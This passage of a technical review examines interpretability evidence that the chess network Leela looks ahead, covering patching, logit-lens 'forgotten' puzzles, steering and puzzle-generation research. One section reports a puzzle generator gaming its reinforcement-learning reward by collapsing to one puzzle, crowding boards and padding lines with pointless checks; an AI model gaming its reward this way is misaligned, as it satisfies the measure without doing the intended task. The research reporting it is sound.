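The order is the same as for the third move in three-move puzzles. In 11223 puzzles, the solver typically sacrifices one piece, then another, before making the decisive move. L12H12 appears to carry information from the fifth move's square to the squares of the third and first moves in these puzzles. Cruz concludes that Leela uses similar mechanisms whether a pattern spans moves one to three or moves three to five.

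If that is right, it counts against the idea that Leela has learned a separate rule for each combination. But the fit is imperfect. In 12334, L12H12 should mainly carry information from the fifth move's square, but it carries information from the third's instead. In 12344, it seems to do something else. The accounts of L12H17 also conflict. According to one passage, the head works in lines that start with a capture on the first square and have different fourth and fifth squares. Another passage lists 11222 and 12223 among the patterns where the head matters most, though neither fits that rule.

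The evidence on the seventh move is much weaker. Patching its target square has a small effect in most of the seven-move patterns. In pattern 1123456, a probe for the seventh move's square does only slightly better on Leela than on a copy with random weights. L12H12 carries a little information from the seventh move's square to the first move's square in three patterns, but in others its important connections involve squares that Cruz could not identify. He concludes that the seventh move is probably near the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

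The selection rules may account for some of this weakness. If Leela's predicted move matched the Lichess record 90% of the time at each of the six moves after the first, its predictions would match the whole recorded line in only about 53% of puzzles (0.9^6). Even a perfect readout of its predictions would then often differ from the record. The small advantage over the random network could also come from general chess knowledge instead of look-ahead, as with the probe for the third move.

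A similar problem affects the opponent's moves. In 12345, probes identify every move's square with high accuracy, but the fourth move, which is the opponent's, is harder to predict than the fifth, which is the solver's. Cruz suggests that Leela represents the opponent's moves less directly. The filter may also be responsible, because it requires only the opponent's first reply to be obvious. At the fourth move, the opponent might have several equally hopeless defences that all allow the same fifth move.

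### Puzzles with two plausible lines

All the experiments so far follow one line, so they cannot show whether Leela considers others. Cruz therefore searched 4,062,423 Lichess puzzles for positions in which Leela is undecided between two. Call them lines A and B. The main rules were:

1. Leela gives each of the two first moves a probability of at least 30%.
2. After either first move, Leela gives one reply at least 70%, and after that reply it gives one third move at least 70%.
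3. One of the two lines is the recorded solution, which is three moves long and does not end in mate.
4. The first and third moves of the two lines land on four different squares, and the replies do not land on the third moves' squares.
5. The puzzle is hard for the weak network, which nevertheless finds the reply obvious.
6. A single small change to the position makes both first moves much less attractive to Leela while leaving them legal.

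Only 609 puzzles passed, or about one in 6,700. The running example fails because it ends in mate. Cruz excluded mates because Leela behaves differently when a mate is near, even if it ranks another move higher.

Lichess records only the correct line, so Leela's move probabilities determine the alternative. Cruz describes the two first moves as about equally good, but Lichess accepts a position only if one move is clearly best. The alternative is therefore usually a mistake to which Leela gives a substantial probability. The two probabilities are also only roughly equal, since the rules allow a split of 70% to 30%, and in half to two-thirds of the puzzles the gap between the two moves was large enough to matter.

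Cruz labeled these puzzles by joining the codes of the two lines, with the more likely line first. In 123425, for example, line A lands on squares 1, 2 and 3, and line B lands on squares 4, 2 and 5. The opponent's reply lands on square 2 in both lines.

When Cruz patched the target square of line B's first move, the log odds of line A's first move consistently rose. Patching line B's third-move square often had the same effect, and the results were similar when the lines were reversed. Interfering with one line made Leela more likely to choose the other. Cruz takes this as evidence that Leela considers several sequences of moves.

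### Why one move rises when another falls

The rise in line A does not by itself show that Leela compared the lines. The policy head turns every legal move's score into a positive weight and divides it by the total weight, so the probabilities always add up to 100%. If one move loses weight, the others automatically gain probability.

Suppose Leela gives A's first move a probability of 45%, B's first move 45% and all other moves 10% in total. Suppose also that patching B's third-move square cuts the weight of B's first move to a quarter of its original value and leaves the other weights unchanged. The probability of A's first move then rises to 68%, and that of B's falls to 17%.

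*Forbidden Facts* (2023), a paper on the language model Llama-2, gives a formula for such changes:

log odds afterwards = log odds before + log(a/b).

Here a is the factor by which the intervention multiplies the answer's weight, and b is the factor by which it multiplies the combined weight of the answer's competitors. In the example, A's weight has not changed, so a is 1. The competitors' combined weight has fallen from 55 to 21.25, so b is about 0.39, and A's log odds rise by 0.95.

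For the same reason, patching the square of B's first move is not very informative. The policy head computes B's score partly from that square, so patching it late in the network will make B less likely and A more likely, whether or not Leela looks ahead.

The third-move squares provide better evidence because the policy head does not use B's third-move square to compute the score of B's first move. If interfering with that square lowers the score, information about that later move must influence Leela's evaluation of the first move. Since the same happens in line A, Leela seems to look ahead along two lines in a single run.

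This could count as search in a minimal sense, because Leela scores each first move based on what comes later and favours the move with the higher score. But the two evaluations might be separate until the policy head's final calculation. In a stronger form of comparison, a flaw in line B would count in favour of line A before that calculation.

Comparing the probability of A's first move with that of the moves outside the two lines could separate the two possibilities. In the example, A's first move is 4.5 times as likely as all those other moves combined, both before and after the patch. If patching B's third-move square raised that ratio in real puzzles, the lines would be interacting inside the network. If the ratio stayed the same, the policy head's arithmetic would be enough to explain the result.

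### Evidence on whether the lines interact

Cruz found little sign that lines A and B interact in the 609 puzzles. Where both lines contain the 112 pattern, L12H12 carries information from the third-move square to the first-move square within each line, but it does not seem to carry much between them.

Work on BT4, a newer Leela network, suggests the same. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the network's computation into many small components, only a few of which are active on any one square. They switched these components off one at a time to find which ones affected a given move, then traced how those components influenced one another. The pathways for different candidate moves ran largely in parallel.

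One of their examples casts doubt on whether the network compares lines thoroughly, at least in that position. White can mate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture with check and 26.1% for another queen capture. Lin and colleagues traced this to the network putting too much weight on defence around White's g2 pawn. A network that followed each line to its end and compared the results should have chosen the mate easily.

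Cruz did find connections between lines in a few positions that he constructed himself. He searched the Lichess database for 112 puzzles in which either of two first moves leads to mate in two, but found none. He suggests that such positions may be so rare that none appeared in Leela's training. But Lichess would have rejected them for having two winning moves, so their absence from the database is not evidence that they are rare in games.

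In the first position he built, Leela chose neither mating line, and L12H12 linked the squares of both only weakly. After he changed the position to make the competing rook moves less attractive, Leela preferred the mating lines and the links became much stronger, including those from the third move's square in one line to the first move's square in the other. These links may be signs of a comparison between the lines, but they do not show how Leela uses the information, and a few artificial positions are not enough evidence.

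The informal test that Jenner described to Filan, with two first moves leading to similar mates, measured the value head, so competition between moves in the policy head cannot explain its result. But two interventions together can lower a win probability near 100% by more than the sum of their separate effects, even if the network doesn't compare lines. If the log odds of winning start at 8 and each intervention subtracts 4, the first lowers the probability from 99.97% to 98.2% and the second lowers it to 50%. The test would be much more informative if it were repeated over many positions and the effects were measured in log odds.

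### The cost of finer sorting

Sorting shows where a head such as L12H12 matters, but each division also leaves fewer puzzles in every group.

Cruz reports four groups of two-line puzzles, containing 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles. They total 267, less than half of the 609, and two of the groups are smaller than the minimum of 50 that he used elsewhere.

Jenner and colleagues' main result, an average of 1.88 ± 0.04 over 22,500 puzzles, gives a rough idea of the uncertainty for smaller groups. With the same variation between puzzles, the margin would be about 0.57 for a group of 111 and 1.0 for a group of 36. Puzzles with the same code should vary less, so the real margins are probably smaller. But the effects are also smaller in two-line puzzles than in one-line puzzles, partly because Leela divides its probability between two moves.

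Finer sorting also multiplies the number of comparisons. Testing 360 heads in four three-move patterns gives 1,440 results, and separating mating from non-mating lines or adding longer patterns gives more. If each of the 1,440 results had a 1% chance of looking important by accident, about 14 would look important. L12H12 is unlikely to be an accident, because its effect is large and Jenner and colleagues had found it without sorting the puzzles. The detailed rules for L12H17 and other heads in particular five-move patterns are much less certain.

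Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which looks for a hypothesis, from confirmatory patching, which tests one. Cruz's work is mostly exploratory. He analysed every pattern with enough puzzles instead of picking a few, which is some protection against choosing convenient examples. But he derived his rules from the same puzzles he used to support them.

New puzzles could provide a proper test. The Lichess file of July 2026 has almost 2 million more puzzles than the one Cruz searched. If the same share of them meets his rules, they should yield about 300 new two-line puzzles. Researchers could write down in advance which squares and heads should matter in each pattern, then run the experiments on puzzles that weren't used to form the rules.

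The two-line set consists of positions that are hard for a weak network, have obvious replies, and in which Leela has no strong preference between two continuations but is otherwise confident about the moves in each. Larger samples chosen this way would be no more typical. Leela might treat alternatives quite differently in a quiet middlegame with six reasonable moves.

### Planning or pattern matching

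Cruz says his experiments cannot settle whether Leela is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. He also warns that they may miss computation spread over many components.

His results narrow the possibilities a little. If L12H12 has the same function for the third move in one puzzle and the fifth in another, Leela is reusing a mechanism, as a network that worked through a line of moves would. But a network that relies on learned patterns could also reuse a mechanism. Leela might have learned that a capture on one square often makes another square important, and might apply this pattern wherever it fits, without working out the position after each move.

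Cruz proposes testing the same abilities on chess positions unlike those in Leela's training, or in versions of chess with slightly different rules. A rule change would be especially useful if it made the usual third move illegal but left the position looking familiar. A network that relied on stored patterns would probably still play the sacrifice.

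## Puzzles solved inside the network but answered wrongly

For the 2024 filtered set, Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela answers correctly. This excludes any puzzle in which Leela computes the combination but then plays something else.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek posted *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* in August 2025. They asked whether Leela refines its choice of move smoothly from one layer to the next. They have since revised the paper and retitled it *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. The new version concentrates on what they call forgotten puzzles, for which some intermediate layer favours the right move but the final output does not.

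### Reading a move from every layer

The policy head normally takes the activations after the last layer as input. The logit lens instead applies the policy head to the activations after an earlier layer, which gives a probability for every legal move at that layer. Researchers developed the lens for language models, and *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork* applies it to Maia-3, the network that predicts people's moves.

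Leela needs a modified version because each of its layers rescales the activations. In outline, a layer computes

h′ = Norm(αh + attention(h)),

new h = Norm(αh′ + feedforward(h′)).

Here h stands for the activations entering the layer, and α is a constant of about 2.34. Attention moves information between squares, and the feed-forward part processes each square separately. Norm shifts and rescales each square's activations to a standard range.

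Leela has 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. To read layer 6, Sandmann and colleagues run layers 0 to 6 as usual. In layers 7 to 14 they set the attention and feed-forward outputs to zero but keep the rescaling, because the policy head takes rescaled activations as input. They also remove the constants that Norm adds in those layers. Keeping the constants changes the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer and barely changes which puzzles count as forgotten.

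This lens has no trained parts. Other versions train a small translator for each layer to reproduce the final output, which would tend to erase the disagreements that define a forgotten puzzle.

One of their examples has the same combination as the running example, with the colours reversed. Black's knight gives check on g3, the h-pawn captures it, and a rook mates on h6. The knight move first becomes the top choice at layer 6, with 27%. A queen check that merely loses the queen leads at layers 9 and 10. At layer 12 the top choice is to move the rook to h6 immediately, without the knight check first. The knight move then rises to 49% at layer 13 and 88% in the final output. Leela solves this puzzle, but if the network had ended at layer 10, the puzzle would count as forgotten.

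To check that the lens's readouts are meaningful, Sandmann and colleagues entered them in a tournament, always playing each readout's top move.

| Readout | Rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Final output | 2268 |

The rating rises at every layer, which would be very unlikely if the lens produced noise. But the readouts play weak chess until near the final layer, and in ordinary positions the middle layers' move rankings have almost no correlation with the final ranking. A correct move at layer 8 therefore needs more evidence before it counts as a solved puzzle.

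### The forgotten set

Sandmann and colleagues changed the original filter's rule for the first move, so that the correct move has to be Leela's top choice at some earlier layer but not in the final output. As before, Leela has to give each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50% once the preceding moves have been played. The changed filter selected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, and the original filter selected 23,601 solved puzzles for comparison.

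They describe the filter with the same thresholds for the weak network as Cruz does. They built on Jenner and colleagues' code, so Cruz's figures now look more likely than the published ones to be those the filter actually used.

Forgotten puzzles make up 27% of the two sets combined, but they are much rarer among ordinary puzzles. The steering results below imply that Ruoss and colleagues' test set of 10,000 puzzles contains about 450 of them, which is 4.5% of the set and roughly two-fifths of the puzzles in it that Leela fails. Forgotten puzzles also appear under the same lens in four other Leela networks, which differ in size, depth and training.

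### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the patching, attention and probing experiments on the forgotten set. Leela often gives the correct move a probability below 10% in these puzzles, so they could not require a corrupted position to push the probability below that level. Instead, they required the corrupted position to lower the move's log odds by at least 1.

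The results resemble those for solved puzzles. Patching the third move's target square has an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers, which fades after layer 11. In more than 10% of forgotten puzzles, removing the entry in L12H12 that links the third move's square to that of the first lowers the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5. In 61.6%, removing this entry has a larger effect than removing the other 4,095 together. Probes find the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles, although probes on a random network also do worse on the forgotten set.

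In one of the forgotten puzzles, Black has a mate in two that begins with the queen capturing on f1 with check. The capture's probability is 88% at layer 12, 31% at layer 13 and 5.8% in the final output, where Leela gives a higher probability to retreating the queen to c8. Removing the one entry in L12H12 lowers the capture's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so some of that probability depends on information about the later move.

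### Could a layer find the solution by chance?

A puzzle counts as forgotten if any of up to 15 earlier readouts (the input and layers 0 to 13) ranks the solution first. If each readout's top move were chosen at random from 30 legal moves, the chance of at least one matching the solution would be 1 − (29/30)^15, or about 40%. Readouts from neighbouring layers are similar, which lowers this chance. But early layers favour captures, later ones often favour checks, and most of the solutions are captures or checks, which raises it.

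The capture on f1 shows how this can happen. It already leads with 46% of the probability after layer 0, when the attention heads have moved information between squares only once. Together with three other queen captures, which lose, it accounts for 98%. Layer 0 seems to give high probability to queen captures in general, and one of them happens to be the solution.

Sandmann and colleagues argue that luck of this kind does not explain the forgotten set as a whole. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the solution still ranks first after the last layer's attention step, and the feed-forward step that follows lowers its rank. A random hit would probably have disappeared sooner, though a fixed bias toward captures could last just as long.

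The patching results are harder to explain by chance. Sandmann and colleagues counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's square did more damage than 95% of patches to random squares. The network met this criterion in 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles suitable for the test, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

In their strictest test, they cut connections in the attention heads and then read the move from layer 13. They used 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and layer 13 ranked the solution first.

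| Connections cut | Solution loses first place |
|---|---|
| Third move's square to first's, in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| All 4,095 others in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| Only the strongest other one in L12H12 | 5.8% |
| Third move's square to first's, in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| The strongest other one in each of these heads | 7.5% |

The comparisons with other connections are necessary because the solution often has only a small lead at layer 13, where its median probability is 39%. Almost any disturbance will sometimes put another move ahead of it, but cutting the connections associated with look-ahead does this much more often.

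The test covers 3,781 puzzles if patching doesn't first have to detect look-ahead in them. Cutting the connection in both heads removes the solution from first place in 32.2% of these puzzles, compared with 8.4% for the control. The difference is about 900 puzzles, or a tenth of the forgotten set. This is a minimum, because information about the later move can also travel by other routes and because the test leaves out puzzles in which another move leads at layer 13. There is therefore strong evidence that a readout depends on look-ahead for the right answer in some forgotten puzzles, and indirect evidence in many others.

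The corrupted positions, where the solution fails, give a simple measure of how often intermediate layers rank the solution move first by chance. If they do so about as often as in the original puzzles, they are responding to how the move looks. A much lower rate means they must be using information about whether the combination works.

### What Leela plays instead

The solutions to the forgotten puzzles are mostly forcing. Of their first moves, 76.9% are checks and 77.9% are captures, so more than half are both. Nearly half of the lines (45.6%) end in checkmate. Yet Leela's final choice is a quiet move in 68.3% of the puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues take this as a sign that a learned preference for safe play overrides the solution.

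The figure for quiet moves is weaker evidence than it looks, because most legal moves in most positions are quiet. A network that dropped the solution for any reason and chose another sensible move would usually play a quiet one. Leela also doesn't always choose a quiet move. In one mating puzzle that it solves internally but answers wrongly, it captures on a7 with the queen instead of sacrificing the queen on c8.

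The share of sacrifices is more informative, but it depends heavily on the puzzle set. Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle a sacrifice if the solver's material relative to the opponent's falls below its starting level at some point in the line.

| Puzzles | Share with a sacrifice |
|---|---|
| Forgotten, filtered set | 87.3% |
| Forgotten, general test set | 57% |
| Solved, general test set | 26% |

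Much of the 87.3% probably comes from the filter, which favours sacrifices. The comparison between forgotten and solved puzzles in the general test set avoids this problem. With about 450 forgotten and 8,856 solved puzzles, roughly 10% of sacrifices end up forgotten, compared with 3% of the rest. (These rates leave out puzzles that no layer solves.)

So Leela more often finds the solution internally but outputs a different move when the solution is a sacrifice. However, sacrifices may also be harder, and Leela may be more likely to lose any hard solution this way. Comparing these puzzles with ones Leela solved at similar Lichess ratings would separate the effect of sacrifices from that of difficulty.

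### The value head's verdict

Leela's value head favors the correct move in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, but this comparison requires running the network again on the position after each move, so it doesn't show that the network had already computed the answer from the original position.

Before the correct move is played, the value head gives the solver on average a 21.6% chance of winning, a 42.1% chance of drawing and a 36.3% chance of losing. After the correct move, the chance of winning rises to 75.6%. For the filtered puzzles that Leela solves, the chance of winning before the move is 63.0%, well above the roughly 40% that p.b. found for solved composed mates.

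Sandmann and colleagues explain the low figure through the policy head's own probabilities. In principle, the value of a position for a player equals the average value after each possible move, weighted by how often the player chooses it:

V(position) = Σ p(m) × V(after m).

With Leela's probabilities, the right-hand side gives an average winning chance of 23.0%, close to the direct reading of 21.6%. More than half of that 23.0% comes from the correct move, which has an average probability of 16.9%. The value head is therefore consistent with a policy head that usually selects a different move.

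This agreement also weakens the claim that Leela has solved the puzzle internally. By the reasoning behind p.b.'s test, a value head with full access to the calculation's result should have predicted a win. Leela's layers may represent the later moves without clearly establishing that they win.

### Steering Leela away from safety

Sandmann and colleagues tried weakening Leela's preference for safe play to test whether it causes the wrong answers. They did not know how Leela represents safety, so they used hand-written evaluation terms from Stockfish 8 (2016), which score features such as king safety and each side's threats.

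For each term c, they measured a layer's preference as the average change in c over all legal moves, weighted by the probability of each move:

preference = Σ p(m) × [c(after m) − c(before m)].

If a layer gives 70% probability to a move that raises the term by 10 and 30% to one that lowers it by 20, its preference for the term is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. On 10,000 positions from games between chess programs, the late layers shift towards moves that protect Leela's own king and reduce the opponent's threats, while their preference for making threats and exposing the opposing king declines.

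Sandmann and colleagues then calculated which small change to the activations at a given layer would most increase the preference in Leela's final output. Averaging over every square of the same 10,000 positions gave one list of 768 numbers, which they scaled to length 1. Call it v. During a run, they changed the activations on all 64 squares to

h′ = h + α × (average size of h) × v.

A negative α weakens the preference. They tried 12 strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, at every layer.

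With so many settings, some would look good by chance, so the researchers chose the strength on a random half of the 10,000 test puzzles, measured the result on the other half, and repeated this 200 times. They did the same with 50 random directions to see how much any disturbance of that size would help.

The best setting reduced the weight on limiting the opponent's threats at layer 13, with α = −0.5. It raised the score on the test set from 88.6% to about 92.4%, gaining 519 puzzles and losing 129. The random directions did much worse. Sandmann and colleagues then applied the same setting to the forgotten set, after removing the 53 puzzles that were also in the test set. Leela now solved 71.7% of the remaining 8,595.

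They also checked whether the steering simply promotes certain types of move. Terms that distinguish captures, checks, sacrifices or quiet moves from other moves tend to steer better. But three of the four safety terms work better than this relation predicts, and the term for the opponent's threats exceeds the prediction by the most.

The results support a causal role for safety preferences, but the 71.7% is not the share of forgotten puzzles that such preferences explain. On the general test set, the same steering solves 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. Together with the total gain of 519, these percentages imply about 450 forgotten puzzles and 700 that no layer solved:

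0.624 × 450 + 0.344 × 700 ≈ 520.

Nearly half of the gain therefore comes from puzzles with no earlier solution to restore. The steering seems to make Leela more likely to attack in general, and every puzzle has a move that works. The 129 losses measure the harm only on other puzzles. Running the steered network on corrupted positions would show whether it also plays sacrifices that fail.

Steering at an early layer gives better evidence of an override. Steering Leela at layer 2 towards exposing the opposing king raises its test score to 92.1%. On the forgotten puzzles that it now solves, the intermediate readouts barely change, and about three-quarters of the improvement comes from the final layer. The steering seems to work mainly by stopping the final layer from suppressing a solution that was already there.

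### Whether the training asked for the wrong move

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether Leela's training would reward the safe move in forgotten puzzles, in which case choosing it would not be a mistake by Leela's own standard. They ran the search that generates Leela's training targets on each puzzle. On average, the target gave the solution a probability of 93.1%, and the solution was the target's top move in 99.4% of forgotten puzzles. If these positions had appeared in training, Leela would have learned to prefer the right move.

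The external search also corrects most of the errors when Leela plays as a full engine. Leela finds the correct first move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles with a budget of eight positions, and in 99.1% with a budget of 2,048.

Leela plays worse without its last layer. Reading the policy from layer 13 makes it about 600 rating points weaker in the tournament, and it fails 23.3% of the puzzles that the final output solves. Layer 13 does give the right first move in 43.7% of forgotten puzzles, where the final output by definition gets none. But those puzzles were chosen because the final output fails on them, so other readouts are bound to look good by comparison.

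### What the solved-only rule hides

When a dataset includes only puzzles that Leela solves, Leela's answer always matches the recorded line. Experiments on these puzzles can show that disrupting look-ahead makes a correct answer less likely, but not how often look-ahead favours the right move and is outweighed by another preference, because all such cases have been excluded. Jenner and colleagues could therefore establish that Leela looks ahead, but not how reliably look-ahead determines its move.

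They had a sound practical reason for the rule, since a wrong answer might mean that Leela was following an unrecorded line. The forgotten puzzles show that researchers can relax the rule if they have another reason to expect the recorded line inside the network. One such reason is that the solution appears at an earlier layer, but choosing puzzles this way also favors positions where look-ahead is more likely to be found.

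Neither set contains the puzzles that no layer solves. Patching could show whether Leela fails to look ahead in those positions or represents the correct later moves but doesn't choose the correct first move at any layer. A more complete dataset would keep every puzzle that passes the difficulty filter and record the probability each layer assigns to the solution. Researchers could then compare groups of solved, forgotten and never-solved puzzles with similar ratings and shares of sacrifices.

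Such a dataset should also include positions in which the tempting combination fails, where a late shift towards safety would be a correction. Researchers could then measure how often the last layers shift Leela away from bad sacrifices as well as good ones.

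## Puzzles selected by search depth or by a network's own concepts

The look-ahead experiments used Little Demon 2 and Leela to select puzzles from a database that people use to practise tactics. Researchers at Google DeepMind have chosen some positions by measuring how deeply a search program has to look before it finds the right move. They have chosen others by using a network's activations to find positions that share a concept the network has learned, whether or not chess players have a name for it.

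### Critical depth

Stockfish searches a position to a depth of one move, then two, then three, and picks a move at each depth. Depth is only a rough guide to the length of the lines, because Stockfish follows some lines further and abandons others early. The critical depth is the first at which it picks the move it will choose after a long search. Feng, Veeriah and colleagues used this measure in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) to train a network that invents puzzles.

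A position has to pass two tests. The first is a version of the Lichess uniqueness rule. It converts Stockfish's evaluation into a winning chance between −1 and 1, and requires the best move to beat the second best by at least 0.5. Selkee, Rissanen and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models*, use the same test and give the conversion as

w = 2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c)) − 1,

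where c is the evaluation in centipawns. If the second-best move leaves the position level, the best one must be worth about three pawns. According to Feng and colleagues, Lichess's own program requires a gap of 0.7, which on this formula is about 4.7 pawns.

The second test is a score for counter-intuitiveness, which must exceed 0.1:

score = 0.8 × (critical depth / 50) − 0.1 × (value of the captured piece / 9).

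The value is 1 for a pawn and 9 for a queen, and 0 if the move captures nothing.

Selkee and colleagues generated a puzzle that, like the running example, has three moves. White puts a rook on b5, a black pawn captures it, and a white pawn advances to b7, one step from promotion. Both lines have the square pattern 112. The depths below are invented, but a search should find the mate in the running example much sooner because the game ends after three moves, whereas in the generated puzzle White still has to promote the pawn and win with the new queen.

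| | Knight sacrifice | Rook sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Moves in the recorded line | 3 | 3 |
| Critical depth | 4 | 12 |
| Score | 0.8 × 4/50 = 0.064 | 0.8 × 12/50 = 0.192 |
| Counter-intuitive | No | Yes |

A solution that captures nothing needs a critical depth of at least 7 to pass, and one that captures a queen needs at least 13. Short mates therefore tend to fail. Feng and colleagues found no examples of Anastasia's mate or two other named mates among the Lichess puzzles that passed. The running example would very probably fail too, even though it passed the filter based on Little Demon 2.

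### Human judgement in the score

Feng and colleagues used human judgement to set the weights in the score. They collected 125 positions from books, Lichess and the early output of their own network, and sorted them by whether the solution would seem counter-intuitive to a player. They tuned the weights on 84 of these positions and tested the result on the other 41. Average precision, which is 1 when all the counter-intuitive positions rank above all the rest, was 0.74 on the test positions. Critical depth alone also reached 0.74, so the deduction for captures added almost nothing.

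Three of the other statistics are more relevant to look-ahead. They track how the move preferences of AlphaZero, the self-taught DeepMind program that inspired Leela, change during its search. Like Leela, AlphaZero combines a policy network with a search. The search can greatly raise the probability of a move to which the network first gave a low probability, which suggests that the move is hard to find at a glance. These statistics reached only 0.44 to 0.61 on the test positions, but they may still be a better way to choose positions for experiments on networks, where it doesn't matter whether people find the solution surprising.

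The test set has only 41 positions, too few to support fine distinctions. Feng and colleagues also chose the final combination by its result on those positions, which makes the 0.74 slightly optimistic.

### Generating puzzles

Feng and colleagues trained a 200-million-parameter transformer on 4.4 million Lichess puzzles to generate new positions square by square. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the network's output and training makes high-scoring output more likely. A position scored 1 if it passed both tests, 0 if it was legal but failed either test, and −2 if it was illegal.

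The table gives the shares of positions that passed before this second stage of training.

| Source of positions | Unique solution | Counter-intuitive | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichess games | 4.32% | 0.71% | 0.03% |
| Lichess puzzles | 95.25% | 2.25% | 2.14% |
| The transformer | 23.44% | 0.93% | 0.22% |
| MaskGIT, the best of four generators | 27.76% | 1.44% | 0.40% |

Reinforcement learning raised the share of the transformer's positions that passed both the uniqueness and counter-intuitiveness tests from 0.22% to 2.5%. The share with a unique solution stayed near 20%, so the improvement came from more of those positions passing the counter-intuitiveness test. About one in eight now did, compared with one in 45 for Lichess puzzles.

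Researchers who only want puzzles with a high critical depth can filter the Lichess puzzles instead of using a generator. If 2.14% of the puzzles in the July 2026 Lichess file pass both tests, the file contains about 130,000 such puzzles, nearly six times as many as Jenner and colleagues used.

The reward was also easy to exploit. In early runs, the network's output collapsed into a single puzzle that earned the reward every time. A bonus for variety produced boards crowded with pieces instead. Feng and colleagues then rewarded a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

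- Its position differed from those of other puzzles by at least six edits, or roughly six pieces.
- Its solution began with a different move.
- The network's own probabilities showed that the position was not too predictable.

Without the condition on the solution, the network changed irrelevant pieces but kept the same combination. To keep the positions realistic, Feng and colleagues penalized large departures from what the network had learned from Lichess and mixed in good Lichess puzzles. They also gave no reward to positions with more pieces of one kind than a player starts with, which cut such positions from more than 30% of the output to about 5%.

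Some generated positions exploited Stockfish by giving the defender pointless checks, which delay the discovery of the solution without making its idea any harder to see. A high critical depth can therefore come from delaying moves, so a dataset selected by depth needs to be screened for them.

Eight players rated 2000 to 2400 on Lichess judged ten puzzles from each of four sources. All the puzzles had passed both tests. On a scale from 0 to 3 for counter-intuitiveness, the automatically selected generated puzzles averaged 1.98, Lichess puzzles 1.70 and puzzles from books 2.05. A hand-picked booklet of generated puzzles averaged the highest, at 2.12. The differences are uncertain with so few puzzles, but they suggest that the selection score doesn't capture everything that surprises people. The players also rated the automatically selected puzzles the least realistic.

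Three well-known experts reviewed the booklet for *Evaluating In Silico Creativity*. They liked much of it but found some positions trivial or unrealistic, and thought the collection lacked the depth of traditional endgame studies. All three admired a puzzle in which White gives check with a rook on g6 and leaves both rooks open to capture. Whichever rook Black takes, White's queen retreats from a7 to a1 to join the attack.

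Black has two reasonable captures, so this puzzle might fail the rule that Little Demon 2 must give one reply a probability of at least 50%. But White's next move is the same after either capture, so an experiment could still look for information about the queen's move on a1. Accepting puzzles in which every reasonable reply leads to the same third move would allow positions that are less forcing into the dataset.

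### Puzzles made to order

Selkee and colleagues trained a masked diffusion model with 268 million parameters to generate positions. It starts with every square hidden and fills in the squares gradually, in any order. A user can request themes, place some of the pieces in advance, or specify the first move of the solution.

After the model was trained on Lichess puzzles, 22.37% of the positions it generated had a unique solution and matched the requested themes. Reinforcement learning raised this to 42.32%. Only 74.66% of Lichess puzzles pass the same test, partly because its uniqueness rule is stricter than Lichess's. The model remained weak on themes that are rare in the training data, such as castling and underpromotion (promoting a pawn to a piece other than a queen).

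The improvement came with fewer counter-intuitive puzzles. The share of positions that passed both of Feng and colleagues' tests fell from 0.41% to 0.23%. In another run, without a specified first move, this share rose to 0.85%, but only 16.40% of positions had a unique solution and the right themes, and the solutions became more alike.

Control over individual pieces could be more useful for experiments than control over themes. In one demonstration, Selkee and colleagues specified a bishop sacrifice on h7 against a castled king and let the model place the remaining pieces. Three of the resulting puzzles begin with the same sacrifice but continue differently. If a network looks ahead, patching should show that different squares matter in each puzzle.

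The model's failures may also be useful, because some of the positions it generates on request will contain a sacrifice that looks right but does not work. Lichess excludes such positions, but researchers could collect them from the model's output by keeping those in which Stockfish rejects the requested move.

### Concepts without names

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read from AlphaZero's activations, although it was trained without human games. Probing for known concepts can only find ideas that people already have. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for concepts that might be new to people. An earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, appeared in October 2023.

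They define a concept as a direction in the network's activations, meaning a list of numbers v that gives each part of an activation a weight. They looked for useful directions as follows:

1. Take two versions of AlphaZero that differ by 75 rating points, and keep positions from its games where their policy heads prefer different moves.
2. For each position, take the best line from AlphaZero's search and a worse line from the same search. Run the network on every position along both lines.
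3. Find a v for which v · z is higher on the best line than on the worse one at every step, where z is the activation. (For a concept that the best line avoids, it must be lower.) Among the possible directions, choose the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which makes most of the weights zero.
4. Use more worse lines, branching off at later moves, to rule out directions that separate the first two lines by accident.

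This produced many directions, so Schut and colleagues filtered them, first by testing whether another network could learn the concept. For each direction, they found positions where AlphaZero's preferred line fitted it. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and measured its agreement with the final version on the rest. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved significantly less. The teachability filter, including the limit on initial agreement, removed 97.6% of the concepts.

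The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues collected activations from AlphaZero's games and from grandmaster games, and found the main directions in each set. They then tried to rebuild v from either set:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games.

A positive value means that AlphaZero's games are better for rebuilding the concept. Concepts had to have a positive value for every number of directions tried, which removed another 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Only about 1.7% of the original concepts passed both filters (0.024 × 0.729).

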